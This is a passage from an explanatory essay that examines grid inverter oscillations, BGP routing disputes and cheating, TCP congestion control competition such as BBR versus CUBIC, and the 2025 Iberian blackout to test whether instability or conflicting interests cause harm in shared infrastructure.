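Most of these events were expensive but minor. Bypasses, relays and limits on output contained them, though usually some equipment was damaged or some generation was lost. After one later oscillation in West Murray, AEMO reported that some generation had disconnected but no customers had lost power. None of the events was as severe as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

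The most serious case in the survey is probably from Britain in August 2019, when an offshore wind farm showed a poorly damped oscillation at 9 hertz. Ten minutes later, lightning struck a power line and weakened the farm's connection. The oscillation grew until the farm's output fell from 799 megawatts to 60, as part of a wider disruption to the British grid. Investigators found that the farm's controls were badly tuned, and the manufacturer corrected them. Instability was only part of the cause of the disruption, but it made the loss of power after an ordinary lightning strike much larger.

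The documented financial harm on power grids is larger from conflicting interests than from instability. Even at pv magazine's doubtful rate of $1 million a day, the West Murray limits would have cost the solar farms about $220 million over seven months. Borenstein and colleagues attributed $4.1 billion of California's power costs in a single summer to market power. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the first is lost output and the second is mostly a transfer from buyers to sellers.

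The record of oscillations is probably incomplete, however. Huang and Gong note that the Texas events of 2017 looked much like ordinary disconnections, and that standard grid monitors were unsuited to detecting them. In Vietnam, monitors that took 50 readings a second missed a 33-hertz oscillation. In the eastern United States, a 22-hertz oscillation showed up as 8 hertz in data with 30 readings a second, because sampling too slowly makes a fast wave look like a slower one. Utilities without faster recorders may have attributed some oscillations to other causes.

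New cases also keep appearing. Parkinson (2026) reported in *Mysterious voltage oscillations* on December 1 that unexplained oscillations in Australia may delay plans to run the grid without conventional generators, and that rooftop or other small-scale solar is suspected. If small-scale solar is the cause, joint studies will be harder to arrange, because the controllers would be spread over many small sites instead of five solar farms.

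## Whether opposed interests end in a grab or in a failure to settle: internet routing

The oscillations on power grids could have happened even if one company had owned every plant, but internet routing can oscillate because network operators want different things. Routing therefore shows whether a conflict of interest leads to a grab, as the second view predicts, or to behaviour that never settles, as the third view allows.

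### How networks choose routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each run by one organisation, such as a university, a company or an internet service provider. The networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which destinations they can reach. Huston (2025) explains in *A Day in the Life of BGP* that the protocol is meant to give all the networks a similar set of reachable destinations, although each has its own paths to them.

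A BGP announcement concerns a prefix, which is a block of internet addresses, and lists the networks that traffic would cross to get there. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, describe how a router handles it:

1. The router discards the route if its own network is already on the list, because traffic would go round in a loop. The operator's rules can also reject the route or set a preference for it.
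2. Among the remaining routes to that prefix, the router picks the one with the highest preference. It compares the length of the lists only if preferences are equal.
3. The operator's export rules determine which neighbours hear about the chosen route. The router adds its own network to the list before passing it on.
4. If the route later changes or disappears, the router replaces or withdraws its announcement, and its neighbours choose again.

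Each network's choice of route changes the options of other networks, so the routers form feedback loops. The preferences behind these choices are often commercial. *BGP updates in 2025* (2026), a yearly review by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, gives the example of a network with two providers that sends its traffic through the cheaper one. Its operator would also like incoming traffic to use that provider, but other networks choose that route.

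### Three networks that never settle

*Interdomain Routing and Games* (Levin, Schapira and Zohar, 2008) uses a small example called Bad Gadget. Networks A, B and C each have a direct link to a destination, D, but A prefers to go through B, B through C, and C through A. If none of them will carry a neighbour's traffic on to the third network, each offers its neighbour a route only while it uses its own direct link.

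| Move | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | A switches to B's route | through B | direct | direct |
| 2 | B switches to C's route and withdraws its own | through B | through C | direct |
| 3 | A has lost B's route and goes back | direct | through C | direct |
| 4 | C switches to A's route and withdraws its own | direct | through C | through A |
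| 5 | B has lost C's route and goes back | direct | direct | through A |
| 6 | A switches to B's route and withdraws its own | through B | direct | through A |
| 7 | C has lost A's route and goes back | through B | direct | direct |

After move 7, the networks are exactly where they were after move 1, so the cycle repeats forever.

No other order of moves would help, because in every arrangement at least one of the three would switch routes. If A stayed on its direct link, C would go through A, B would have to use its direct link, and A would then switch to B. If A stayed on the route through B, it would offer C no route, so C would use its direct link. B would then switch to C, and A would lose its route.

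By the shared-objective test, the conflict is necessary for the cycle. If all three wanted the shortest route, each would use its direct link and never change. By the retuning test, changing the timing does not stop the cycle, since a longer wait between moves only slows it down. Compatible policies do stop it. For example, if A alone came to prefer its direct link, C would settle on the route through A and B would settle on its direct link.

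Opposed interests have therefore produced instability without a grab. Levin and colleagues score a network's first choice as 1/2, its second as 1/4 and endless switching as 0, so all three networks would be better off if they agreed to stay on their direct links. This resembles a social dilemma but fails Dawes's first condition, which here would require that going through a neighbour be the better choice whatever the others do. A network can go through its neighbour only while that neighbour uses its own direct link, and no network keeps what it gains.

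The three networks' preferences may also be less opposed than they look. Wang, Schapira and Rexford (2009), in *Neighbor-Specific BGP*, blame a restriction in BGP, which makes a router pick a single best route before it checks what it may offer each neighbour. If B could send its own traffic through C while still carrying A's traffic over its direct link, and the other two could do the same, each network would permanently have its first choice. Wang and colleagues propose that routers choose the best permitted route for each neighbour separately, which would not change the networks' preferences or how fast they react. They note that existing equipment can forward different neighbours' traffic along different paths.

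### Two networks that can settle in two ways

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, describe a milder case, which they call Disagree. Networks A and B each have a direct link to D, but each prefers to reach D through the other. This can end either with A going through B while B uses its direct link, or the reverse.

If A switches first, B receives A's new route, rejects it as a loop because it passes through B, and stays on its direct link. A gets its first choice and B its second. If both switch at the same moment, each rejects the other's new route as a loop and returns to its direct link. Each then receives the other's direct route and switches again, and they continue this way without settling for as long as they switch at the same time.

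A small difference in timing ends this oscillation, as taking turns did for the two heating units, and so would a shared preference for short routes. The retuning test therefore separates Disagree from Bad Gadget, although both begin with the same kind of preference. Retuning Disagree doesn't resolve the conflict, however, because the network that moves first simply gets the route it prefers. More generally, whenever a set of policies has two or more stable outcomes, some timing of the messages will keep the routes changing forever.

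### When settling is guaranteed

Griffin and colleagues generalized these examples as the stable paths problem, in which each network ranks its acceptable routes to one destination. A solution is an equilibrium in which every network has the highest-ranked route that its neighbours' choices make available. Bad Gadget has no solution, and Disagree has two.

Griffin and colleagues call the source of the trouble a dispute wheel. It is a ring of networks, each with its own route to the destination, in which every network ranks its own route no higher than the one that goes round the ring to the next network and then follows that network's route. Bad Gadget contains a wheel of three networks, and Disagree contains a wheel of two. Griffin and colleagues proved that without a dispute wheel there is exactly one solution, and that their simplified version of BGP always reaches it, whatever the timing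 and even after links fail.

A dispute wheel does not always cause an oscillation, but it can make a system fragile. In another of their examples, a fourth network's own link to the destination keeps a version of Bad Gadget stable. If that link fails, no solution remains and the oscillation begins. The loss of a single line exposed the instability of the inverters in Texas and West Murray in much the same way.

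Griffin and colleagues proved that checking in advance whether routes can settle is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method answers it quickly for every large network. Their proof turns logic puzzles into routing problems. Copies of Disagree serve as switches that can rest at true or false, and copies of Bad Gadget keep oscillating unless the switches satisfy the puzzle's conditions. Deciding whether the routes can settle is then as hard as solving the puzzle. In practice, an engineer would also lack the necessary information, because networks rarely publish their full policies.

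Gao and Rexford found a way round both obstacles. They start from the usual contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider for connection to the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their respective customers for free. Routing is certain to settle if three conditions hold:

- No network is its own customer through a chain of contracts.
- Every network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers or providers.
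- A network passes on routes from its peers and providers only to its customers.

Firms have a financial incentive to behave like this. Customers pay for their traffic, so a firm earns money on routes through its customers, whereas carrying traffic between two providers costs it money and earns nothing. No firm needs to reveal its policy or consult the others.

Bad Gadget breaks these conditions. Suppose D is a customer of A, B and C. A's direct route to D is then a customer route, so A may prefer the route through B only if B is also its customer. Likewise, C must be B's customer and A must be C's customer. A would then be an indirect customer of itself, which the first condition forbids.

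Gao and Rexford suggest that such business habits may explain why nobody had yet seen internet routing diverge. But Griffin and colleagues wrote that it was not known whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability that other researchers had observed. If Gao and Rexford are right, routes stay stable because each firm pursues its own profit, which counts against any simple link between conflict and harm.

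Common ownership can remove this protection. Griffin and colleagues note that many service providers run several networks, and restrictions that make sense between independent firms may not hold between networks with the same owner. *Astragalus*, a 2026 work on repairing network settings, describes a real incident that may be of this kind. Engineers added two switches to one group in a production network. A second group was already configured to give low preference to routes from the first. One switch in the second group therefore passed over a direct route from a new switch and chose one that looped back through a third group. It then withdrew its earlier announcement, which removed the route it had just chosen, and the route flapped among three switches. *Astragalus* names the low preference as a direct cause, so the switches' rules conflicted whether or not their owners' interests did.

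### Whether a network gains by cheating

The discussion so far has assumed that every network follows the protocol honestly. Levin and colleagues found that a network could do better by departing from it, even where honest routing is certain to settle.

In their example, network M reaches D through network P. P prefers to go through network Q, which has a direct link to D, so M's traffic takes the path M–P–Q–D. M prefers M–P–D, so it falsely tells Q that it has its own direct link to D. Q prefers going through M and switches. P loses its preferred route through Q and falls back on its direct link, which gives M the shorter path. P is worse off, and Q's traffic doesn't follow the route M announced. The example is compatible with Gao and Rexford's conditions.

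This is a grab, and the routes stay stable while it lasts. Retuning would not help, because M profits from the lie at any speed, but a shared objective would remove M's reason to lie. M gains what others lose, as J.P. Morgan did in the electricity market, so this isn't a social dilemma.

Levin and colleagues then proved that a network cannot gain by cheating if there is no dispute wheel and every network can verify that its neighbours really have the routes they announce. This covers every kind of manipulation, including deliberately setting off an oscillation elsewhere to get a better route. Even a group of networks cannot gain by colluding unless at least one member loses. The absence of dispute wheels therefore helps protect against cheating as well as preventing oscillation.

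In a hijack, a network announces addresses that belong to someone else. In a leak, it passes routes to neighbours that should not receive them, for example by offering one provider's routes to another. Either can be deliberate or a mistake. *BGP Route Analysis and Management Systems* (Stewart and Antoszkiewicz, 2009) describes how a customer's faulty settings can leak thousands of routes to a large provider, which then announces them to its peers. If a peer has a safety limit on the number of routes it accepts, its router resets the connection, and communication between the two large providers breaks down. Nobody gains from this cascade, which starts with an error and spreads through the safety limit.

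*Current Options for Securing Global Routing* (Fiebig, 2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, lists two checks that provide partial verification. Route origin validation checks whether a network is entitled to announce a prefix. It would not catch M, because D's addresses do belong to D. Autonomous System Provider Authorization lets a network publish a list of its providers. It could expose M's false link if D had published a list without M on it.

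A network can also take too much without lying. *The Tragedy of the Internet Routing Commons* (2011) models routing as a shared resource that each network has a reason to overuse. The tables in which routers store routes are one such resource. A network that splits its addresses into smaller prefixes and announces them differently to different neighbours gains control over how traffic reaches it, but routers across the internet must store the extra routes. APNIC found that in IPv6, the newer address system, the share of prefixes not covered by a larger announcement fell from 75% in 2012 to 45% in 2025. Some networks split their addresses to defend against hijacks, so fear of hijacks adds to the overuse. But APNIC sees no sign that the growth in updates will soon make the full table too much for routers to carry.

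### Flapping links and the damping that made things worse

A faulty link can also make routes come and go, regardless of policy. Each time the link fails and recovers, the router beside it withdraws the route and announces it again, which engineers call route flapping. The cause lies outside the routing system, and repairing the link stops the flapping, whereas Bad Gadget oscillates even when every link works. The two look alike to a distant router, which receives only a stream of route changes.

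In the 1990s engineers introduced route flap damping, which makes a router ignore a route that changes too often. Mao, Govindan and colleagues explain how it works in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002). A router keeps a penalty score for each prefix from each neighbour. Under Cisco's default settings, a withdrawal added 1,000 points, a change of path added 500, and the score halved every 15 minutes. The router stopped using the route when the score passed 2,000 and accepted it again when it fell below 750.

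Suppose a link fails three times, two minutes apart. Just after the third failure, the score is

1,000 × (1 + 2^(−2/15) + 2^(−4/15)) ≈ 2,743.

It takes 15 × log₂(2,743/750), or about 28 minutes, to fall to 750. That is reasonable for a link that keeps failing.

Mao and colleagues found that a single failure could have the same effect. In their example, networks 1 to 5 all connect to one another, and an outside network, X, connects only to network 5. Network 1 withdraws its route to a destination. Network 5 loses its direct route through network 1 but still has the routes that the others had offered, all of which also depended on network 1. It tries these dead routes one after another and announces three of them to X before it sends a withdrawal. X's router counts three changes of path and one withdrawal, for a score of almost 2,500. When network 1 restores its route a little later, X ignores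 the route for at least 15 minutes, though it is working. Under the stricter settings that operators recommended at the time, one withdrawal and one new announcement could shut out a route for up to an hour.

Old information causes this failure, as it did in the delayed heating unit, and nobody gains from the failure. Each network acts on routes that its neighbours have already lost, and the damping treats the search for a new route as if it were a faulty link.

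*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) reports that damping severely penalised sites for being well connected, since more connections mean more update messages. Many operators had turned it off. The paper recommends new settings that suppress persistent flapping and leave ordinary changes alone. Fiebig's 2026 draft still lists damping as an option but makes no recommendation for or against it, leaving the decision to each operator.

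Damping does not resolve policy conflicts either. Griffin and colleagues note that it makes the resulting oscillations run in "slow motion" and does not show operators what causes them.

### How common oscillation is

APNIC's review of how often routes change found that in December 2025, fewer than 5% of the unstable prefixes in IPv4, the older address system, produced half of all IPv4 updates, and 50 networks produced a third of all IPv4 updates. These prefixes stayed unstable for weeks rather than hours, while most of the internet was very stable. APNIC thinks much of the instability is probably oscillation between competing routing policies.

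BGP update messages don't record why a route changed, so the cause has to be inferred. Smith (2025), who works on the routing data project RouteViews, was asked about some persistently noisy prefixes and could only speculate. In *Noisy prefixes in BGP*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Smith suggested faulty infrastructure, internal routers that fail to settle, a runaway script and defective BGP software, among other possible causes. Policy oscillation may therefore be common, but nobody has shown that these prefixes are Bad Gadgets.

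BGP's minimum waiting time can limit the number of messages an oscillation produces, even where it cannot stop the oscillation. After announcing a route, a router usually waits 27 to 30 seconds before it announces another change to the same neighbour. With a 30-second wait, a route that never settles can cause at most 2,880 announcements a day on one connection. APNIC considers this wait the most likely reason BGP behaves so well. The wait also slows ordinary changes, and routes now take an average of up to about 50 seconds to settle.

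APNIC's figures are less useful for studying hijacks and leaks, which the review does not count. A simple hijack changes the network at which a route originates, and changes of origin were the rarest type of update. Slightly less than 30% of IPv4 updates changed the network next to the origin, and about 70% changed the path in some other way. A leak also changes the path without changing the origin, so the figures do not separate leaks from ordinary updates. The number of updates is also a poor measure of harm, because a hijacker may need only one announcement to divert traffic, while an oscillating route can generate thousands and affect very few users.

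From 2018 until late 2022, about 20% of the IPv6 prefixes seen from APNIC's measuring point changed each day, instead of the usual 10%. APNIC suspects an oscillation in one of the networks that supplied its data. Such faults can go unnoticed for months because applications that cannot connect over IPv6 quickly switch to IPv4.

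## Whether easy defection ruins a shared resource: congestion control

A network operator controls its own routes, but every computer on the internet helps control how fast data flows. A sender that speeds up while others slow down gets more of a shared link, and few networks check for this. The internet is therefore a natural test of the second view, that a motive and an easy opportunity are enough to ruin a shared resource. If that view is right, greedy senders should have ruined the internet.

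Data travel in packets. When packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, the router holds them in a queue and drops new arrivals once the queue is full. The receiving computer acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the time between sending a packet and getting its acknowledgment is the round-trip time. Many senders use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which gives each connection a window, the number of unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. A window of 10 packets and a round-trip time of a tenth of a second allow 100 packets a second. Congestion control is the set of rules for adjusting the window or the sending rate.

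### The collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, investigated with his colleague Mike Karels. Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) traces such collapses to a feedback loop that began with badly designed timers.

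TCP resends a packet if no acknowledgment arrives in time. The standard advice was to wait twice the average round-trip time, which works only while a network carries up to about 30% of its capacity. On busier networks, round-trip times vary so much that many packets are merely late when the timer runs out. The sender then sends a second copy, which lengthens the queue, delays other packets and sets off more timers. Jacobson describes the result with a simple rule:

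load now = new traffic + *γ* × previous load.

Here *γ* is the fraction of the previous interval's load that is left over, including the extra copies it causes. If 10 new packets arrive in each interval and *γ* is 0.5, the load settles at 20 packets. If *γ* is above 1, the load grows exponentially unless the senders slow down at least as quickly.

This loop can occur without competing users. Jacobson recorded a single transfer on a path with 20 kilobytes a second available. The old software used only 35% of that capacity and sent some of the data five times. A new version, which started with one packet and increased its window gradually, resent no data.

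In a second experiment, four pairs of machines shared one link. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats, and only 75% of the link's capacity carried useful data. With the new software, about 1% of packets were repeats, and the senders together used the link's full capacity after about 20 seconds of damped oscillation.

The collapse was therefore dynamic instability. It would have happened even if one person had owned all the machines, and engineers fixed it by changing timers and windows. Users also had a selfish reason to install the fix, since it made their own transfers faster.

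### How restraint makes shares equal

Jacobson's software adds one packet to the window in each round trip without a loss and halves the window when it detects a loss. Engineers call this additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and both lose a packet whenever they fill the link.

| | First sender | Second sender | Gap |
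|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| After the first loss | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Link full again | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| After the second loss | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Link full again | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| After the third loss | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 |

Halving both windows halves the gap, and adding the same amount to both leaves the gap unchanged, so the shares approach 50 each. If both windows grew by the same percentage, they would go from 40 and 10 back to 80 and 20, and the first sender would always have four times as much as the second. Jacobson also warns that percentage growth would cause wild oscillations, because it is easier to overload a network than to clear it.

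The example assumes equal round-trip times. A sender with a shorter round trip adds packets more often, so it gets a larger share. This bias is hard to remove because, according to *Fairness and stability of end to end congestion control*, changes meant to alter how TCP divides capacity can easily make the whole system unstable.

### When compliant senders oscillate

Senders that all follow the rules can still oscillate if the delay is long or the link is fast. *Linear Stability of TCP/RED and a Scalable Control* (Low, Paganini and colleagues, 2003) describes simulations of 50 senders on a link that carries 9,000 packets a second. The router used random early detection (RED), which drops or marks a growing share of packets as the average queue lengthens, so that senders slow down before the queue is full. With a round-trip delay of 40 milliseconds, the average window stayed steady. At 200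 milliseconds, the window and the queue oscillated in a limit cycle. Adding short web transfers that used up to 30% of the link changed neither result.

For identical senders with large windows, Low and colleagues proved that the system is stable near its equilibrium if

(*ρc*³*τ*³ / 4*N*²) × (*cτ*/2*N* + 1 + 1/*αcτ*) < 1.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *c* is the link's capacity in packets per second.
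- *τ* is the round-trip time in seconds, including time in the queue.
- *N* is the number of senders.
- *ρ* is how much the chance of a mark or drop rises for each extra packet in the average queue.
- *α* is the weight that the router gives to the newest reading when it averages the queue.

The limit of 1 applies when packets reach the link almost at once, and it is lower otherwise.

Doubling either the capacity or the round-trip time multiplies the left side by between 4 and 16, so fast links with long round-trip times are the most likely to oscillate. If the capacity doubles, each sender's window doubles, so each halving removes twice as many packets. Halvings also happen twice as often. Adding senders, unlike adding heating units to a room, makes the system steadier because each sender has a smaller window.

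The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and it is very cautious. In the simulation at 40 milliseconds, the left side is about 30 even with no queueing delay, yet the network was steady. The formula is therefore a better guide to what makes oscillation more likely than to when it starts.

Lowering *ρ* reduces the oscillation but leaves a longer queue. Low and colleagues describe another rule, under which senders react less strongly if their round trips are long, and links adjust their signals more slowly if their capacity is high. This rule is stable near equilibrium at any delay and capacity, so retuning can in principle stop the oscillation. The harm is also limited, consisting of uneven delays, extra losses for short transfers, and wasted capacity when the queue runs empty.

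### Nine connections against one

A sender can defect without changing any software by opening extra connections, each of which obeys the rules. If it opens nine connections across a link where a rival has one, and all ten get equal shares, it gets 90% of the link's capacity.

If the rival also opens nine, each user's share returns to 50%. Opening nine is the better choice in both cases, since it raises a user's share from 50% to 90% against one connection and from 10% to 50% against nine. But more packets are lost when both users open nine. In the model used by Low and colleagues, the link must drop or mark a fraction of packets equal to about 2/*w*², where *w* is each connection's window in packets. With two connections on a path that holds 200 packets, each window is 100 and the fraction is 0.02%. With 18 connections, each window is about 11 and the fraction is 1.6%, or 81 times as high.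 This meets both of Dawes's conditions for a social dilemma, but the harm is small, because more than 98% of packets still get through.

The sender could get the same 90% with a single connection that adds nine packets per round trip instead of one. That increment is a controller gain, but it also affects the sender's share of the link. The retuning test is therefore misleading here, because lowering the gain would end the unfairness even if the owner had raised it out of greed. The shared-objective test still works, since an owner who cared equally about both users would have no reason to raise the gain.

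Widespread greed could cost more than this calculation suggests. In 2002, Akella, Seshan and colleagues, in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, analysed a game in which every sender adjusts its congestion control to maximize its own throughput. The result depended on how senders recover from losses and how routers manage their queues:

| Loss recovery | Router queue | Result when everyone is selfish |
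|---|---|---|
| Older method (Reno) | Drops packets only when full | Reasonably efficient |
| Newer method (SACK) | Drops packets only when full, or uses RED | Very inefficient |

Reno recovers slowly when it loses several packets from one window, so a sender that transmits too aggressively slows itself down. With SACK, the receiver reports exactly which packets arrived, and the sender can quickly resend the rest. This faster recovery also means that transmitting too aggressively slows the sender down less.

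Akella and colleagues concluded that the older internet could have withstood selfish users but that the internet of their time was vulnerable. They found that a simple change to routers would restore efficiency. The change builds on CHOKe, which compares each arriving packet with a random one from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same connection. A connection that fills most of the queue loses the most packets, and the router needs no record of who is sending. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* also makes the general point that the outcome of selfish behaviour depends on how the network's switches serve their users.

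### BBR and CUBIC

Websites send much of the internet's data, so their choice of congestion control matters more than their visitors'. The usual choice has been CUBIC, which cuts its window by 30% after a loss and then grows it along a cubic curve. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, whose original version mostly ignores losses. BBR estimates the path's available rate and shortest round-trip time, and limits the data in transit to twice their product.

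*Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) cites an estimate from late 2019 that BBR already carried more than 40% of downstream traffic. Companies that adopted it, including Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify, most often gave better throughput as their reason. A few BBR senders among many CUBIC senders take much more than an equal share of the bandwidth. Adopting BBR can therefore resemble defection, although Google also designed it to reduce delays.

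The advantage shrinks as more senders adopt BBR. In one case of the model by Mishra and colleagues, where all CUBIC senders cut their windows together, BBR senders take a fixed total share however many there are. Suppose that share is 60 megabits per second on a link of 100 with ten senders:

| BBR senders | Each BBR sender gets | Each CUBIC sender gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 |
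| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 13.3 |

With six BBR senders, the link stays fully used and no sender gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. A BBR sender that changed to CUBIC would get 8 instead of 10, and a CUBIC sender that changed to BBR would get 8.6. This isn't a social dilemma, because the greedier choice no longer benefits a sender once enough others have made it.

In experiments with 50 senders, Mishra and colleagues found mixed equilibria where the model predicted them, except when the router's queue was very large. Larger queues favoured CUBIC. When senders had different round-trip times, those with the shortest round-trip times kept CUBIC at equilibrium.

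The model covers only long, steady transfers. Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, pointed this out in a mailing-list discussion started by Taht (2022), *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, and noted that web pages and other short transfers behave differently. Experiments by Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023), *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*, suggest that the mixed outcome will not hold everywhere.

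Competition between the two may also fail to settle. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, found that it often oscillates, which models of the equilibrium cannot show. The cycle works like this:

1. About every 10 seconds, BBR almost stops sending for 200 milliseconds so that the queue can drain and it can measure the shortest round-trip time.
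2. If CUBIC's window is large at that moment, its packets keep the queue from emptying. BBR's estimate is then too high, by about 34% in one experiment.
3. The high estimate raises BBR's limit on data in transit. BBR sends more, packets are lost, and CUBIC shrinks its window.
4. At the next measurement, the queue empties and BBR gets a correct, lower estimate. BBR sends less, and CUBIC grows until it distorts a later measurement.

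BBR thus acts on an old reading for 10 seconds, as the delayed heating unit did for one step. In tests with ten senders, the rates oscillated when one to five of them used BBR, and the shares were most unequal in those cases. BBRv2 and BBRv3 reduce the oscillation, but Scherrer and colleagues found that they still have drawbacks in fairness or responsiveness.

This case supports the third view. Companies adopted BBR partly to get more throughput, but none of them wanted the oscillation. If they all cared about equal shares, they could avoid the oscillation by agreeing on one algorithm. Google's engineers have reduced it by retuning BBR.

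### Starvation without greed

Senders that all use the same algorithm can still get unfair shares. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, studied algorithms that try to keep delays short and steady, some by aiming to keep about four packets in the queue. Four packets of 1,500 bytes take 0.5 milliseconds to cross a link of 96 megabits per second, and 0.05 milliseconds at 960. A measurement error of 0.45 milliseconds can therefore make a sender misjudge its proper rate by a factor of ten. Wi-Fi can vary delays by tens of milliseconds for reasons unrelated to congestion.

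Arun and colleagues proved that one of two senders can get an arbitrarily small share if these unrelated variations are more than twice the range of delays at which the algorithm settles. They call this starvation. An algorithm of this kind can have at most two of three properties: high throughput, a small range of delays, and protection from starvation. In tests on emulated links of 120 megabits per second, two senders with the same algorithm got very different rates:

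| Algorithm | Difference between the senders | Slower sender (Mbit/s) | Faster sender (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBR | Round trips of 40 and 80 milliseconds | 8.3 | 107 |
| Copa | One packet arrived 1 millisecond early for one sender | 8.8 | 95 |
| PCC Vivace | One sender's acknowledgments came only every 60 milliseconds | 9.9 | 99.4 |
| PCC Allegro | One sender randomly lost 2% of its packets | 10.3 | 99.1 |

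Reno and CUBIC were unfair too, but in simulations where one receiver delayed its acknowledgments, the faster sender got only about three times the throughput of the slower one. When the faster sender fills the link, it loses packets and cuts its window, which gives the slower sender time to increase its own. The large swings in Reno and CUBIC therefore protect slower senders, and an algorithm whose swings are too small doesn't provide that protection.

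Slashdot's *Network 'Jitters' Confuse Packet-Routing Algorithms, Make Unfair Congestion Inevitable* (2022) quotes Arun as telling an interviewer that this unfairness happens "even when everybody cooperates", although someone who saw only the final rates might conclude that the faster sender was greedy. Starvation also differs from typical instability because the rates can stay unequal without oscillating. It still passes the retuning test, since removing the stray delays or letting the queue vary more would prevent it.

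*FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, May 2026) presents the first congestion control algorithm with a proven limit on unfairness when delays vary. Older algorithms use delay or loss to signal each sender's fair rate, which can differ by orders of magnitude between links. FRCC uses the signal only to convey how many senders share the link, and each sender estimates the link's capacity separately, so a small error in the signal causes only a limited error in the rate. A Linux kernel implementation shared links fairly in tests where leading algorithms starved a sender. FRCC doesn't protect against greedy senders, because each sender chooses whether to run it.

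### Why greed has not caused a collapse

Senders have been able to defect easily for decades. Greedy senders have taken capacity from other users, but they have not caused a collapse like the one in 1986. Several reasons are plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

Few people choose their congestion control, because it comes with an operating system or a server, so a few companies decide for everyone else. Mishra and colleagues think the internet has avoided collapse for many years because the vast majority of senders used well-understood rules. But a few companies can also change a large share of traffic quickly, as happened with BBR within about three years. Other infrastructure has the same protection where a few manufacturers supply most controllers. For example, SMA stabilized five Australian solar farms with new inverter settings, though a bad default would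 spread just as easily.

Senders also gain little from greed when links have spare capacity. Jacobson wrote that his networks usually ran below half their capacity. Spare capacity would protect cloud services in the same way until demand used it up. Spare capacity is expensive on power grids, and California's shortage in 2000 gave sellers a chance to push up prices.

Some routers use fair queueing, which gives each sender or connection its own queue and serves the queues in turn. This removes the benefit of sending too fast and prevents starvation. Each queue must belong to a user rather than a connection, because otherwise a user with nine connections would get nine turns. Jacobson argued that only routers have enough information to share capacity fairly, but Arun (2022), in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, notes that fair queueing costs money to deploy. Where routers don't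 use it, it cannot be the explanation. The method would also work for a cloud service that can identify each customer's requests as they arrive. It would not help with oscillating inverters, because every plant on a weak line affects the same voltage.

The last explanation is that overusing a link does not destroy it. Unlike an overfished lake, which produces fewer fish the next month, an overused link can carry as much data tomorrow as today. Jacobson observed that if the old software had resent only the packets that routers dropped, its behaviour would have been "anti-social but not self-destructive". Akella and colleagues found inefficient equilibria, so greed can still waste capacity, but senders could recover it by slowing down.

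This explanation also applies to other resources that recover immediately, such as processor time, but not to resources that overuse depletes. Nor does it apply where each extra unit is worth a lot of money. A faster download is worth little to most users, whereas J.P. Morgan's electricity bids earned it millions of dollars.

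## What part dynamics and incentives played in recent large outages

Greedy senders have not brought down the internet, but other shared infrastructure has failed on a large scale since 2024. Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, much of Amazon's cloud service failed that October, and data centres in Northern Virginia twice dropped off the grid together. Each event had several causes. A failure can start with faulty software and continue because of a setting that someone had a financial reason not to change, so the shared-objective and retuning tests work better on each cause separately than on a whole event.

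### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report on 20 March 2026. The accompanying slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), call the event Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first due to excessive voltage.

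Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a power line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of its current. Suppose a line produces 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power, and absorbs 100 at full current. At half the current it absorbs only 25, so it supplies the other 75 to the grid and raises the voltage.

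Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity that day. Only ten conventional plants, fewer than usual, were continuously adjusting their reactive power to control voltage. Most of them were in the centre and north, while wind and solar output was highest in the southwest. Voltage has to be controlled locally, so plants in the north could do little to help the southwest.

The Iberian grid first oscillated half an hour before the blackout, from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 hertz, or once every 1.6 seconds. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, the panel traced this to unstable converters in one area of southern Spain. Converters include the kind of inverter that oscillated in Texas and West Murray. Bialek blames a malfunction in the controls of one solar plant, which he does not name. A slower oscillation of about 0.2 hertz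 followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which Spain and Portugal swung against eastern Europe. Engineers had known of this second pattern for years. Some large generators lacked the stabilisers that help to damp it.

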